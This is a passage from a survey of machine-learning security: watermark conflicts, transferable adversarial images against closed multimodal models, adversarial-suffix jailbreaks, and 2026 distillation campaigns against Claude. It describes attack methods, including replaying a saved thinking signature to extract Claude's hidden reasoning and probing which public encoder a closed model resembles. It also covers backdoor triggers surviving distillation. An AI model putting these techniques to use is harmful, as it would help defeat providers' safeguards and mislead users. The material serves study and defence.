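Providers can also use adversarial examples to prove ownership. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, describes some methods that identify a stolen model by testing whether adversarial examples built on the original also fool the suspect. If they do, the shared weaknesses are evidence of theft. Such evidence may be harder to obtain for copies of hardened models if those copies inherit some robustness, as Khaled and colleagues found.

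### Why some protections clash

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that overfitting and memorisation explain many of these side effects. They measure how strongly a model has memorised a training example as

mem = P(correct label | example in the training set) − P(correct label | example left out)

A watermark depends almost entirely on memorisation. With ten classes and arbitrary labels, a model not trained on a watermark image should give the assigned label about 10% of the time. After training on the watermark images, the CIFAR-10 model gave the assigned label 97% of the time. The average memorisation score, which is the difference between these two rates, was therefore about 0.87.

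This explains why watermarks conflict with *differentially private training*, which protects the people whose data is used for training by limiting how much any single example can influence the model. Szyller and Asokan found that this training reduced the share of watermark images that the model classified with their assigned label from 97% to 36% for digits, from 99% to 30% for clothing and from 97% to 12% for CIFAR-10. Radioactive data became less effective but still worked, and dataset inference was unaffected.

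These drops aren't equally serious. By Szyller and Asokan's formula for confidence in a watermark, an unmarked ten-class model would match at least 30 of 100 labels by chance about once in 40 million cases, so a court might still accept 30 matches as proof. An unmarked model would match at least 12 about 30% of the time, so only the CIFAR-10 watermark had become useless.

The researchers then tried to resolve the conflicts by exempting the marks from the other protection during training. This restored the watermarks on privately trained digit and clothing models, though it may have weakened the privacy guarantee. It helped little with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, while the watermark's success fell from 97% to 90%. Radioactive data remained useless. Weakening one protection to preserve the other didn't produce a good compromise either.

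*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) proposes a way to predict some conflicts without training every combination of defences. For protections applied at different stages, it predicts a conflict if the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. For example, a watermark based on planted wrong answers should fail when the provider adds a defence against poisoned training data. The rule also fits radioactive data, which depend on the sensitivity to small changes that adversarial training reduces. The rule doesn't explain why a watermark lowers robustness, since in that case the watermark still works and the other protection is weakened.

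These conflicts can arise even if no single company chooses both protections. Szyller and Asokan describe a provider that buys radioactive training data from one company and trains its model on a platform that adds a watermark. Adversarial training by the provider destroys the data seller's proof of ownership, and the platform's watermark makes the model easier to fool. Szyller and Asokan recommend that sellers of data and training services say in advance which kinds of training are incompatible with their products.

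*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) reports that researchers still lacked a comprehensive evaluation of such interactions. None of the 11 software libraries it reviews could measure how a defence against one risk affects another. The authors' own library lets a provider harden a model and then test how easily it can be copied. They note that most research in this area still uses old image-classification benchmarks, and they extended the library to a language model with 3 billion parameters. Their two tests on that model concern triggers planted in its training data, so they do not show whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to copy.

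## Misleading closed models without copying them: attacks built on public models

An attacker who only wants a model to give wrong answers may not need to copy it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, fooled Clarifai's commercial image classifier with pictures they prepared using networks that anyone can download. They did not know Clarifai's model or its training data, and they did not train a model on its answers. Researchers have since used the same approach against closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

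### Rehearsing on several public networks

Liu and colleagues took five public networks trained on ImageNet and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They altered the photographs to fool one network, then tested them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% of the non-targeted examples, which only had to cause some wrong answer, also fooled another network, depending on the pair. Targeted examples had to produce a chosen class, and the second network gave that class for at most 4% of them.

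The researchers did better by attacking four networks at once and keeping the fifth as the target. If pⱼ is the probability that network j gives to the chosen class, the attacker alters the picture to reduce

−ln(¼ · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄))

A change that exploits an oddity of one network raises only one of the four probabilities, so the attack favours changes that work on several networks. The fifth network gave the attacker's chosen class for 11% to 46% of the pictures. In the non-targeted version, it misclassified at least 94% of them.

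Clarifai returns several words from its own list of labels, which differs from ImageNet's, so the researchers judged its answers by eye. Of 100 targeted pictures built on one network, 57 got labels that had nothing to do with the photograph, but only 2 got labels close to the chosen class. With four networks, these numbers rose to 76 and 18. When the researchers altered a photograph of a viaduct towards "window screen", Clarifai's labels included "window" and "wall". Using four networks also changed the pictures more, by about 31 brightness levels out of 255 instead of 24. That probably doesn't explain the improvement, because larger changes had not helped targeted pictures built on a single network.

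### Giving one picture the features of another

A multimodal model answers questions about images in free text, so the attacker has no fixed list of classes to aim at. The attacker instead chooses a second picture and tries to make the model describe that one, while a person still sees the first.

Most such models pass an image through a *vision encoder*, a network that converts it into lists of numbers called features. The language model receives only these features. According to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), many multimodal models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. Several versions of CLIP are public. If an altered picture has nearly the same features as the second picture in several public encoders, a closed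 encoder trained on similar data may also give the two pictures similar features.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, built an attack on this idea and called it M-Attack. It measures how alike two lists of features u and v are by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

M-Attack changes the first picture in small steps that raise this similarity, averaged over three versions of CLIP. At each step it compares random crops of the two pictures. Comparing whole pictures instead brought the features closest together but fooled the closed models least often, apparently because the changes fitted the public encoders too closely. A change that still works after cropping must put recognisable parts of the second picture into many regions of the first. Using one encoder instead of three reduced success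 by about 40%.

To measure success, Li and colleagues had the closed model describe both the altered picture and the second picture. Another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counted as a success. The attack changed no pixel by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255, about a fifth of the change in the attack on MetaMind.

| Closed model | At most 4 levels | At most 8 levels | At most 16 levels |
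|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

An older attack that matched whole pictures on a single encoder succeeded at most 2% of the time with the same 16-level change, so the size of the change doesn't explain the newer attack's success rates. The newer attack also worked on 94% of pictures sent to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives little protection because it happens in text, after the encoder has encoded the picture wrongly.

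### Results on models from 2026

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), much of the same group, improved the attack in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that two crops of the same picture gave almost unrelated gradients even when they largely overlapped. The encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of squares, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every square. The new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, which cancels much of this variation. It also matches the altered picture to a few other pictures that resemble the target picture.

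Jia and colleagues also match features of small regions, and constrain poorly matching regions less. They vary the picture's brightness and colour balance while building it, so that the attack depends less on how one encoder processes the picture.

The table gives results for a limit of 16 levels. The earlier attack is M-Attack in the first three rows and M-Attack-V2 in the others.

| Study | Closed model | Similarity required | New attack | Earlier attack |
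|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 60% | 40% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.3 | 61% | 40% |
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 | 61.4% | 32.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.5 | 81.2% | 55.3% |

The first three rows use 100 pairs of pictures each, so chance could move a rate of 60% by about 10 points either way. Jia and colleagues used 1,000 pairs, so their figures are more precise. In further runs with other settings, M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra was mostly between 60% and 70%. Adding two more public models to the surrogates raised it to 73%.

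Newer models have not become steadily harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% of pictures with GPT-4o to 40% with GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different language models to rate the descriptions, so only large differences between these rates are meaningful.

The success rate depends just as much on what counts as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) required a similarity of 0.8, and M-Attack succeeded on only 22.4% of pictures with GPT-4o and 2.1% with GPT-5.4. With a threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues measured a success rate of 21.9% for the same attack on GPT-5.4. In the tests of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, people had assigned keywords to each second picture, and only 20% of the model's descriptions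 matched all of them. The attacker can often get the main subject of the second picture into the answer, but rarely the whole scene.

Attacks also succeed much less often when the changes are smaller. When Zhao, Li and colleagues limited changes to 4 levels, none of the attacks they tried succeeded against the GPT-6 models on more than 20% of pictures. With 8 levels, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51%.

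A provider can also clean incoming images before the encoder processes them. Jia and colleagues tested six cleaning methods on six closed models, using 100 pairs per model. On average, their attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without cleaning, 80.3% with JPEG compression, and 58.7% with the most effective method, a network that reconstructs the image. Cleaning doesn't depend on keeping the model secret, but in these tests even the best method stopped fewer than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

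### Finding the boundary with queries alone

An attacker without a useful surrogate can search for an adversarial example by querying the target directly. Two such methods, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, need only the target's labels. They start from an input that the target misclassifies, move it towards the original input until it is only just on the misclassified side of the decision boundary, and then look for nearby points that are still misclassified but closer to the original. Boundary Attack tries random steps, while HopSkipJump sends a batch of slightly different inputs around a boundary point and uses their labels to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

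Suppose the attacker wants to get a message at (2, 2) past the two-feature filter, which blocks a message when 2·x1 + x2 − 4 > 0. They know that (0, 0) passes, so they repeatedly halve the line between the two points and reach the boundary at about (1.33, 1.33), which is 0.94 from the original message. They then try neighbouring points and find that (1.25, 1.45) passes and is slightly closer, at 0.93. More steps like this bring them close to (1.2, 1.6), the nearest point on the boundary, at a distance of 0.89. The attacker now has nearly the best change for this message but no copy of the filter, so they must search again for the next message.

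The choice between searching and copying therefore depends on how many adversarial examples the attacker wants. If a copy takes C queries and each search takes q, copying takes fewer queries in total for more than C/q examples. Juuti and colleagues used about 110,000 queries to copy the traffic-sign classifier, and estimated that a related method without a copy would need several hundred queries per picture. At 500 queries per picture, copying takes fewer queries for more than 220 pictures.

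Copying also takes fewer queries than it used to. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) describes an attack that copied an image classifier with 45,000 queries, using only artificial images, whereas two earlier attacks of this kind used 8 million. At 500 queries per search, the break-even point would be 90 pictures for the newer attack and 16,000 for the earlier ones. The targets differ, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Yu and colleagues' largest query budget against commercial classifiers was 3,320, which would be enough for only about seven searches.

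The search has the advantage over both kinds of surrogate that the attacker knows the finished input works. But it requires many nearly identical queries, which the detector of Chen and colleagues is designed to detect.

### Language models and the public models they come from

Some jailbreaks of language models use an *adversarial suffix*, a short string of apparently meaningless text that the attacker adds to a forbidden request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated when a suffix made for one request and model also works on others in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four small open models, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, 10,000 in total, and also tested every suffix on the other 99 requests.

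They relied on an earlier finding about how models represent harmful requests. Subtracting a model's average internal numbers for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a *refusal direction*. Moving its internal numbers in this direction makes the model more likely to refuse.

Three properties correlated with transfer. Suffixes worked more often on requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction on their own, and suffixes that pushed the model's internal activations further from this direction transferred better. Shifts at right angles to the direction also correlated with transfer, but less strongly, and the strength varied between models. Similarity in meaning between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

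Transfer also depended on which model the attacker started from. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 did on Llama 3.2. If this holds more generally, attacks built on a well-protected public model will transfer better than those built on a weak one.

All four models are open, so the study doesn't measure how often suffixes fool a closed service. It does suggest that keeping a model closed makes it harder to predict which suffixes will work, because the strongest predictors are measurements inside the target model. An attacker without that access would have to estimate them on a public model or simply try the suffix.

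That estimate should be better when the closed model comes from a public one. Many companies download a public *base model*, train it further on their own data (*fine-tuning*), and keep the result secret. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who knows which base model a service uses and has its parameters, but can't query the service while preparing the attack.

The researchers built jailbreak prompts on several base models and tested them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts built on a fine-tuned model's own base model worked better against it than prompts built on an unrelated one. This held for every base model, so the advantage can't simply come from one of them producing stronger prompts than the rest.

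They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the base model's internal numbers alone, which successful prompts would also work on the fine-tuned versions. The classifier's success suggests that part of the weakness exists before fine-tuning and survives it. One attack prepared on a popular base model might therefore work on many companies' services, including future ones. Tan and colleagues also propose a defence against their attack and report that it doesn't reduce the service's ordinary performance.

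A shared base model also complicates earlier evidence that stealing a model makes it easier to fool. When He and colleagues copied text classifiers, both the targets and most of the copies started from public BERT. Some of the transfer of attacks they measured from copies to targets may have come from this shared starting point rather than from training the copies on the targets' answers.

### What does secrecy still add?

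The attacks on closed multimodal models succeed often enough to show that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe. Secrecy may still help, because a copy of the model could be a better surrogate than a public model.

Wallace and colleagues' translation test comes closest to a fair comparison. Attacks built on the copy fooled Google's system about twice as often as attacks built on public human translations. A nearly exact copy works even better. Examples built on one fooled Jagielski and colleagues' small digit classifiers every time. Attackers have no comparable copy of a large multimodal model, so keeping such a model secret at least prevents them from being certain that their attacks will work.

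More queries can also make a copy much more useful for fooling the original model, even when its accuracy improves little. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), an attacker copied a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, starting from a network trained on generated images. Raising the number of queries from 10,000 to 200,000 improved the copy's accuracy only from 84.22% to 87.8%, but raised the non-targeted transfer rate from 68.79% to 99.32%. Limiting queries would therefore have done more to prevent deception than to reduce the copy's accuracy. However, the experiment did not compare the copy with a public model.

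The tests by Zhao and colleagues, who copied Clarifai's service in 2023, also don't show whether a free public model would have been good enough. They compared the transfer rates of copies that different extraction methods had produced with 2,000 queries each, which shows only which of those methods works best for an attacker.

Transfer rates from separate papers can't show whether a copy or a public model is the better surrogate, because the attacks and the permitted changes differ. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and found noticeable differences in how well their examples transferred. A test of one copy against one public model could therefore favour either by chance.

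Hiding a model's architecture and training method may protect its answers less than one would expect. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) stopped training public surrogates early and used them to attack image classifiers without querying them. The resulting examples reduced the targets' accuracy below random guessing and beat the best earlier method by seven to ten percentage points. These surrogates were more dangerous than one with the target's own architecture and training procedure, which researchers had assumed was the worst case for a provider.

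For multimodal models, the choice of vision encoder seems to matter more. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies altered images that make AI agents ignore price limits. The attack succeeded about 82% of the time on a standard CLIP encoder, 52% on a CLIP variant, and 45% and 39% on two other kinds of encoder. The paper calls the test preliminary, but the results suggest that a provider with an unusual encoder benefits from keeping it secret, while one that uses a public encoder is vulnerable as soon as an attacker guesses which.

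An attacker can make that guess with few queries. To choose surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao, Li and colleagues tried pairs of public encoders on closed models. The encoders in the table differ in the size of the squares they divide an image into.

| Pair of public encoders | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 14-pixel squares | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel squares | 94% | 6% | 92% |
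| CLIP, 16-pixel squares | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP, 32-pixel squares | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Claude 3.7 looked robust against three of the four pairs, but the fourth, which was the least effective against the other two models, fooled it 70% of the time. This may partly explain why M-Attack fooled Claude 3.7 only 37% of the time in an earlier test, since only one of M-Attack's three encoders used 32-pixel squares. Anthropic's secrecy about its encoder protected the model only against attackers who picked the wrong surrogate.

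Trying all four pairs at 100 altered pictures each takes 400 pictures. The attacker learns from the target's answers which public model resembles it, without training a copy on those answers. Each query is a different photograph, so a detector that looks for nearly identical queries would probably miss the test.

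## Theft without deception: the distillation campaigns against language models

In 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude language models, accused Chinese competitors of collecting millions of Claude's answers to train their own models. Nothing in the accusations suggests that the competitors also wanted Claude to give its customers wrong answers, whereas the attackers in the previous section fooled closed models without copying them.

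Most of the figures below come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Outsiders can't check the figures, because they can't see a provider's traffic.

### From three laboratories to seven

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* named three laboratories that had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each exchange is one query and its answer.

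| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and using and coordinating software tools |

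MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A competitor that wants the best available teacher would switch like this, whereas an attacker preparing to fool a particular model would have more reason to keep querying that one.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers that ran networks of accounts. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and reports from other companies. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

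The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A detector that examines each customer separately would have plenty of queries to work with, but the individual requests looked harmless. One example was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. It became suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

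*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) notes that Google and OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of such campaigns in February. OpenAI made its accusation in a letter to Congress. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known campaign, which it said ran from April 22 to June 5.

By September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. It gave totals for five of them. The last column divides each total by the number of days in the period.

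| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

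The totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, almost twelve times the February figure. Anthropic may have become better at recognising theft, so the theft itself may have grown by less. Some exchanges also produced no new material to imitate. Over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

### Replies, objections and government action

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

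One objection is that the accused companies did what the whole industry does. Fortune (2026) asked where standard practice begins, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. The accusers also trained their models on other people's text, often without asking permission. This doesn't refute the accusations, but it makes unauthorised learning as such harder to object to. Anthropic's stronger complaint is about the methods, which it says included false identities, stolen credit cards and other customers' stolen access keys.

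In April, the White House responded to the accusations with a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on the subject. Bahrad Sokhansanj, who describes these steps in a Lawfare commentary, argues that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also treats the benefit of distillation as the central question. Anthropic's February and September reports count exchanges but don't quantify the improvement in any accused laboratory's models. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures for these experiments.

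### What one language model learns from another

A classifier returns a single label, but a language model answers a prompt x with a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂, … The thief trains the copy to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, by reducing

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each token adds −ln p to the loss, where p is the probability that the copy gives to the token the target wrote. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. A 500-token answer gives the copy 500 predictions to improve, compared with one for a label.

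Written-out reasoning is especially useful to the thief. If the thief asks for 17 × 24 and gets only "408", the copy learns one result. If the target also writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the sum is 408, the copy can learn a method that works for other numbers. Many language models write such reasoning before they answer, and providers increasingly hide it. Interconnects suggests that Google soon stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models probably because it feared distillation.

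A laboratory can also use Claude's judgement to shape a new model without training it on any answer that Claude wrote. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which is useful for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with higher grades more likely.

The resulting models are copies of Claude only in a loose sense. The laboratories already had their own models and wanted to improve them at tasks such as coding. They didn't need the models to repeat Claude's mistakes or wording, so the relevant measure is how much the models improved, not how often their answers match Claude's.

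An experiment on smaller models shows how far a copy's accuracy and its similarity to the target can diverge. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compares six ways of copying a model with 70 billion parameters. Each starts from a model with 8 billion parameters and uses 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six sets of test questions. Similarity measures how close the copy's answers to open-ended prompts are in meaning to the target's, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1.

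| Method | How the copy learns | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Learns to prefer the target's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | Imitates the target's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Imitates only the part of each answer that solves the task | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Imitates full answers, including answers to follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
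| LoRD | Compares the target's answers with its own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a network that tells its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 |

The Model Leeching copy was almost as accurate as the best copy, although its answers were the least similar to the target's. The copy with the most similar answers came fourth in accuracy. The comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how much accuracy any copy gained from the target, because it leaves out the small model's accuracy before training.

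More queries didn't reliably help either. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, accuracy hardly changed for SeqKD, rose slightly for SODA, and fell for Model Leeching and QEDKS. The alleged campaigns used millions of queries, stronger targets and written-out reasoning, so these results might not apply to them.

### Tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning

The laboratories used deception to get the most valuable answers, according to Anthropic, although they may not have wanted wrong ones. Claude's interface summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, so the laboratories looked for prompts that would reveal the full reasoning.

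Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A third method was to ask Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into various languages.

Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a feature called the *thinking signature*. Claude returns this code in place of its full reasoning, so that Anthropic's system can look the reasoning up when the customer continues the conversation. The attack had three steps:

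1. Send Claude a request and save the signature that comes back with the answer.
2. Start a new session and submit the saved signature.
3. Get Claude to turn the signature back into the full reasoning.

These prompts make Claude break its provider's policy, so they are close to jailbreaks. A technique for misleading the model helped the thief, as adversarial examples did in the copying of image classifiers, but here Claude leaked the information directly by breaking the policy.

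A defence against misuse can also hinder theft, although the thief can look for similar skills in other models. Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against harmful requests in that field. The safeguards degraded the attack, and Anthropic says it saw Zhipu's employees switch to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

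### The trade in other people's conversations

A laboratory can obtain a model's outputs without sending its own queries. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from such vendors, and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. This service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own.

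Two laboratories collected conversations by sending their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users who thought they were talking to its Kimi model. It showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data.

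Providers have difficulty recognising these conversations as theft. Real customers wrote the requests for their own purposes, so detectors such as HODA have little to detect. If a laboratory buys the transcripts afterwards, it never contacts the provider. The provider can look for the reseller's accounts, but it can't tell from a customer's question that someone will later sell the answer.

The customers also lose control of their data. The forwarded material included passwords that gave access to a Russian government database, and the internal plans of a Chinese technology company. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably has links to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that another company would receive their requests.

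### What fell by 90 to 99%

In October, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that "early evidence" suggested new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measure. The first controls how reasoning moves between accounts, which should hinder attacks that replay a saved signature. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third targets persistent offenders with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests.

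Another measure prevents new accounts from editing the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning. The reasoning is encrypted, but attackers often changed the earlier messages to make Claude reveal it.

The Straits Times reports that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which is a fall of 90% to 99%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the amount was too small to measure on some days and that Anthropic banned some accounts in less than two hours.

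The measurement covers only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's own platform. It doesn't cover ordinary answers, which can also train a model, or show whether the laboratories' models stopped improving. Attackers spread their requests across Anthropic's interface, other companies' cloud services and other providers, so some of the extraction may have moved elsewhere. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to recognise, so the measured amount would fall if a laboratory switched to a method that Anthropic didn't detect.

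CNN Chile reports that Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the new defences. The fall therefore shows that the measures stopped the known methods, but it doesn't show how well they would work against attackers who adapt.

The defences affect honest customers too. Some developers had to update their software. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Since September 24, it has charged for blocked requests in areas where the rate is that low, so a few customers may pay for requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue from distillers.

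### Ten defences tested on smaller models

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* also tests ten published defences, using a target with 72 billion parameters and copies that started from a model with 7 billion.

| Type of defence | Methods tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting suspicious queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | MMD and SEAT recognised the generated questions of QEDKS, but SeqKD's questions, drawn from existing collections, looked largely like normal traffic |
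| Altering answers to make them less useful for training | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | The effect depended on the copying method. Trace Rewriting was the most consistent, but its effect was modest |
| Hiding marks in answers | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | The marks often failed to show up in the copy |
| Testing a suspected copy | DuFFin | It didn't consistently rate copies as closer to the target than unrelated models |

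A thief can also rewrite the marked answers before training. Copies trained on unaltered answers had an accuracy of 58.3% and a similarity of 0.374. With paraphrased answers, accuracy was between 56.1% and 56.7%, but similarity fell to between 0.140 and 0.173. Translating the answers into French and back lowered both further, with accuracy between 48.6% and 51.1% and similarity below 0.1.

A competitor would lose little by paraphrasing, because it needs accuracy more than similarity. In the benchmark, paraphrasing weakened one of the three kinds of mark. The results couldn't show that it removed the other two, because the copies hadn't clearly inherited them.

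These results help explain why Anthropic's accusations rely on account data. Anthropic would have stronger public evidence if anyone could examine a competitor's finished model and find traces of Claude in it, but the tested methods can't yet do that reliably.

### Do copies lose the original's safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety argument is that distilled models gain Claude's abilities without its protections against misuse. The harm would fall on third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack planned with the copied model. It wouldn't make Claude's own answers less reliable, so it isn't a breach of the target's integrity.

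Anthropic uses separate classifiers to block dangerous requests and bans accounts that misuse Claude. Training another model on Claude's answers does not copy these safeguards.

A copy might, however, learn Claude's own tendency to refuse from examples. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether a comparable behaviour survives distillation. They trained two "teacher" models to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, and trained other teachers on material from two science tests. They then trained four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions. Some learned only from the text, and others from the teacher's probabilities for every token.

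| What the small models might inherit | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, GPQA science test | 26.25% | 31.06% | 31.06% |
| Correct answers, ARC-Challenge science test | 72.74% | 75.90% | 75.24% |
| Refusals when the trigger is present | 0.75% | 1.12% | 57.50% |

Models trained on the teachers' text gained some knowledge but almost never refused when triggered, although the teachers did so at least 99% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues explain that ordinary responses contain little sign of a behaviour that appears only under a special condition. The teachers' output probabilities carry more information, and models trained on them often picked up the behaviour.

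Commercial language models mostly return text, so the experiment supports Anthropic's claim. A laboratory that asks Claude about programming will receive few refusals, so its model will have few examples of when to refuse. But the experiment used an artificial trigger in a small model, which differs from the safety training of a large one. A laboratory that also asked about dangerous subjects would collect refusals, and its model could learn from them unless the laboratory removed them.

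A laboratory can add its own safeguards to a distilled model, so distillation doesn't have to leave the model without any. Anthropic points to GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model whose parameters anyone can download. According to CNN Chile, CAISSI, a US government centre, rated it the most capable downloadable model for cyber operations, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. This is a reason to worry about GLM-5.3, but it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from distillation, because a laboratory that developed the same skills independently could also release a model with weak safeguards.

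### Would a distilled model help someone fool its teacher?

If a model trained on Claude's answers shares some of Claude's weaknesses, an attacker could use it to test jailbreaks before trying them on Claude. None of Anthropic's accusations describes this, and there is little published evidence on whether it would work.

A 2025 study by Angell and colleagues, cited briefly by Mansurov and colleagues, found that jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations, and that distillation on harmless data increases transfer. This suggests that a thief who asked a model only about programming might still get a better surrogate for developing jailbreaks against it. The study doesn't show how large the effect would be for a closed commercial model.

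The copy of Google's translator also gives some reason to expect an effect, since it was a better surrogate than a model trained on human translations. But that copy learned its target's only task from millions of the target's answers. A laboratory that distils Claude adds Claude's answers to a model with its own architecture and training data, and has no reason to make that model agree with Claude. The Model Leeching copies show that a model can learn to solve the same tasks as its target while giving quite different answers.

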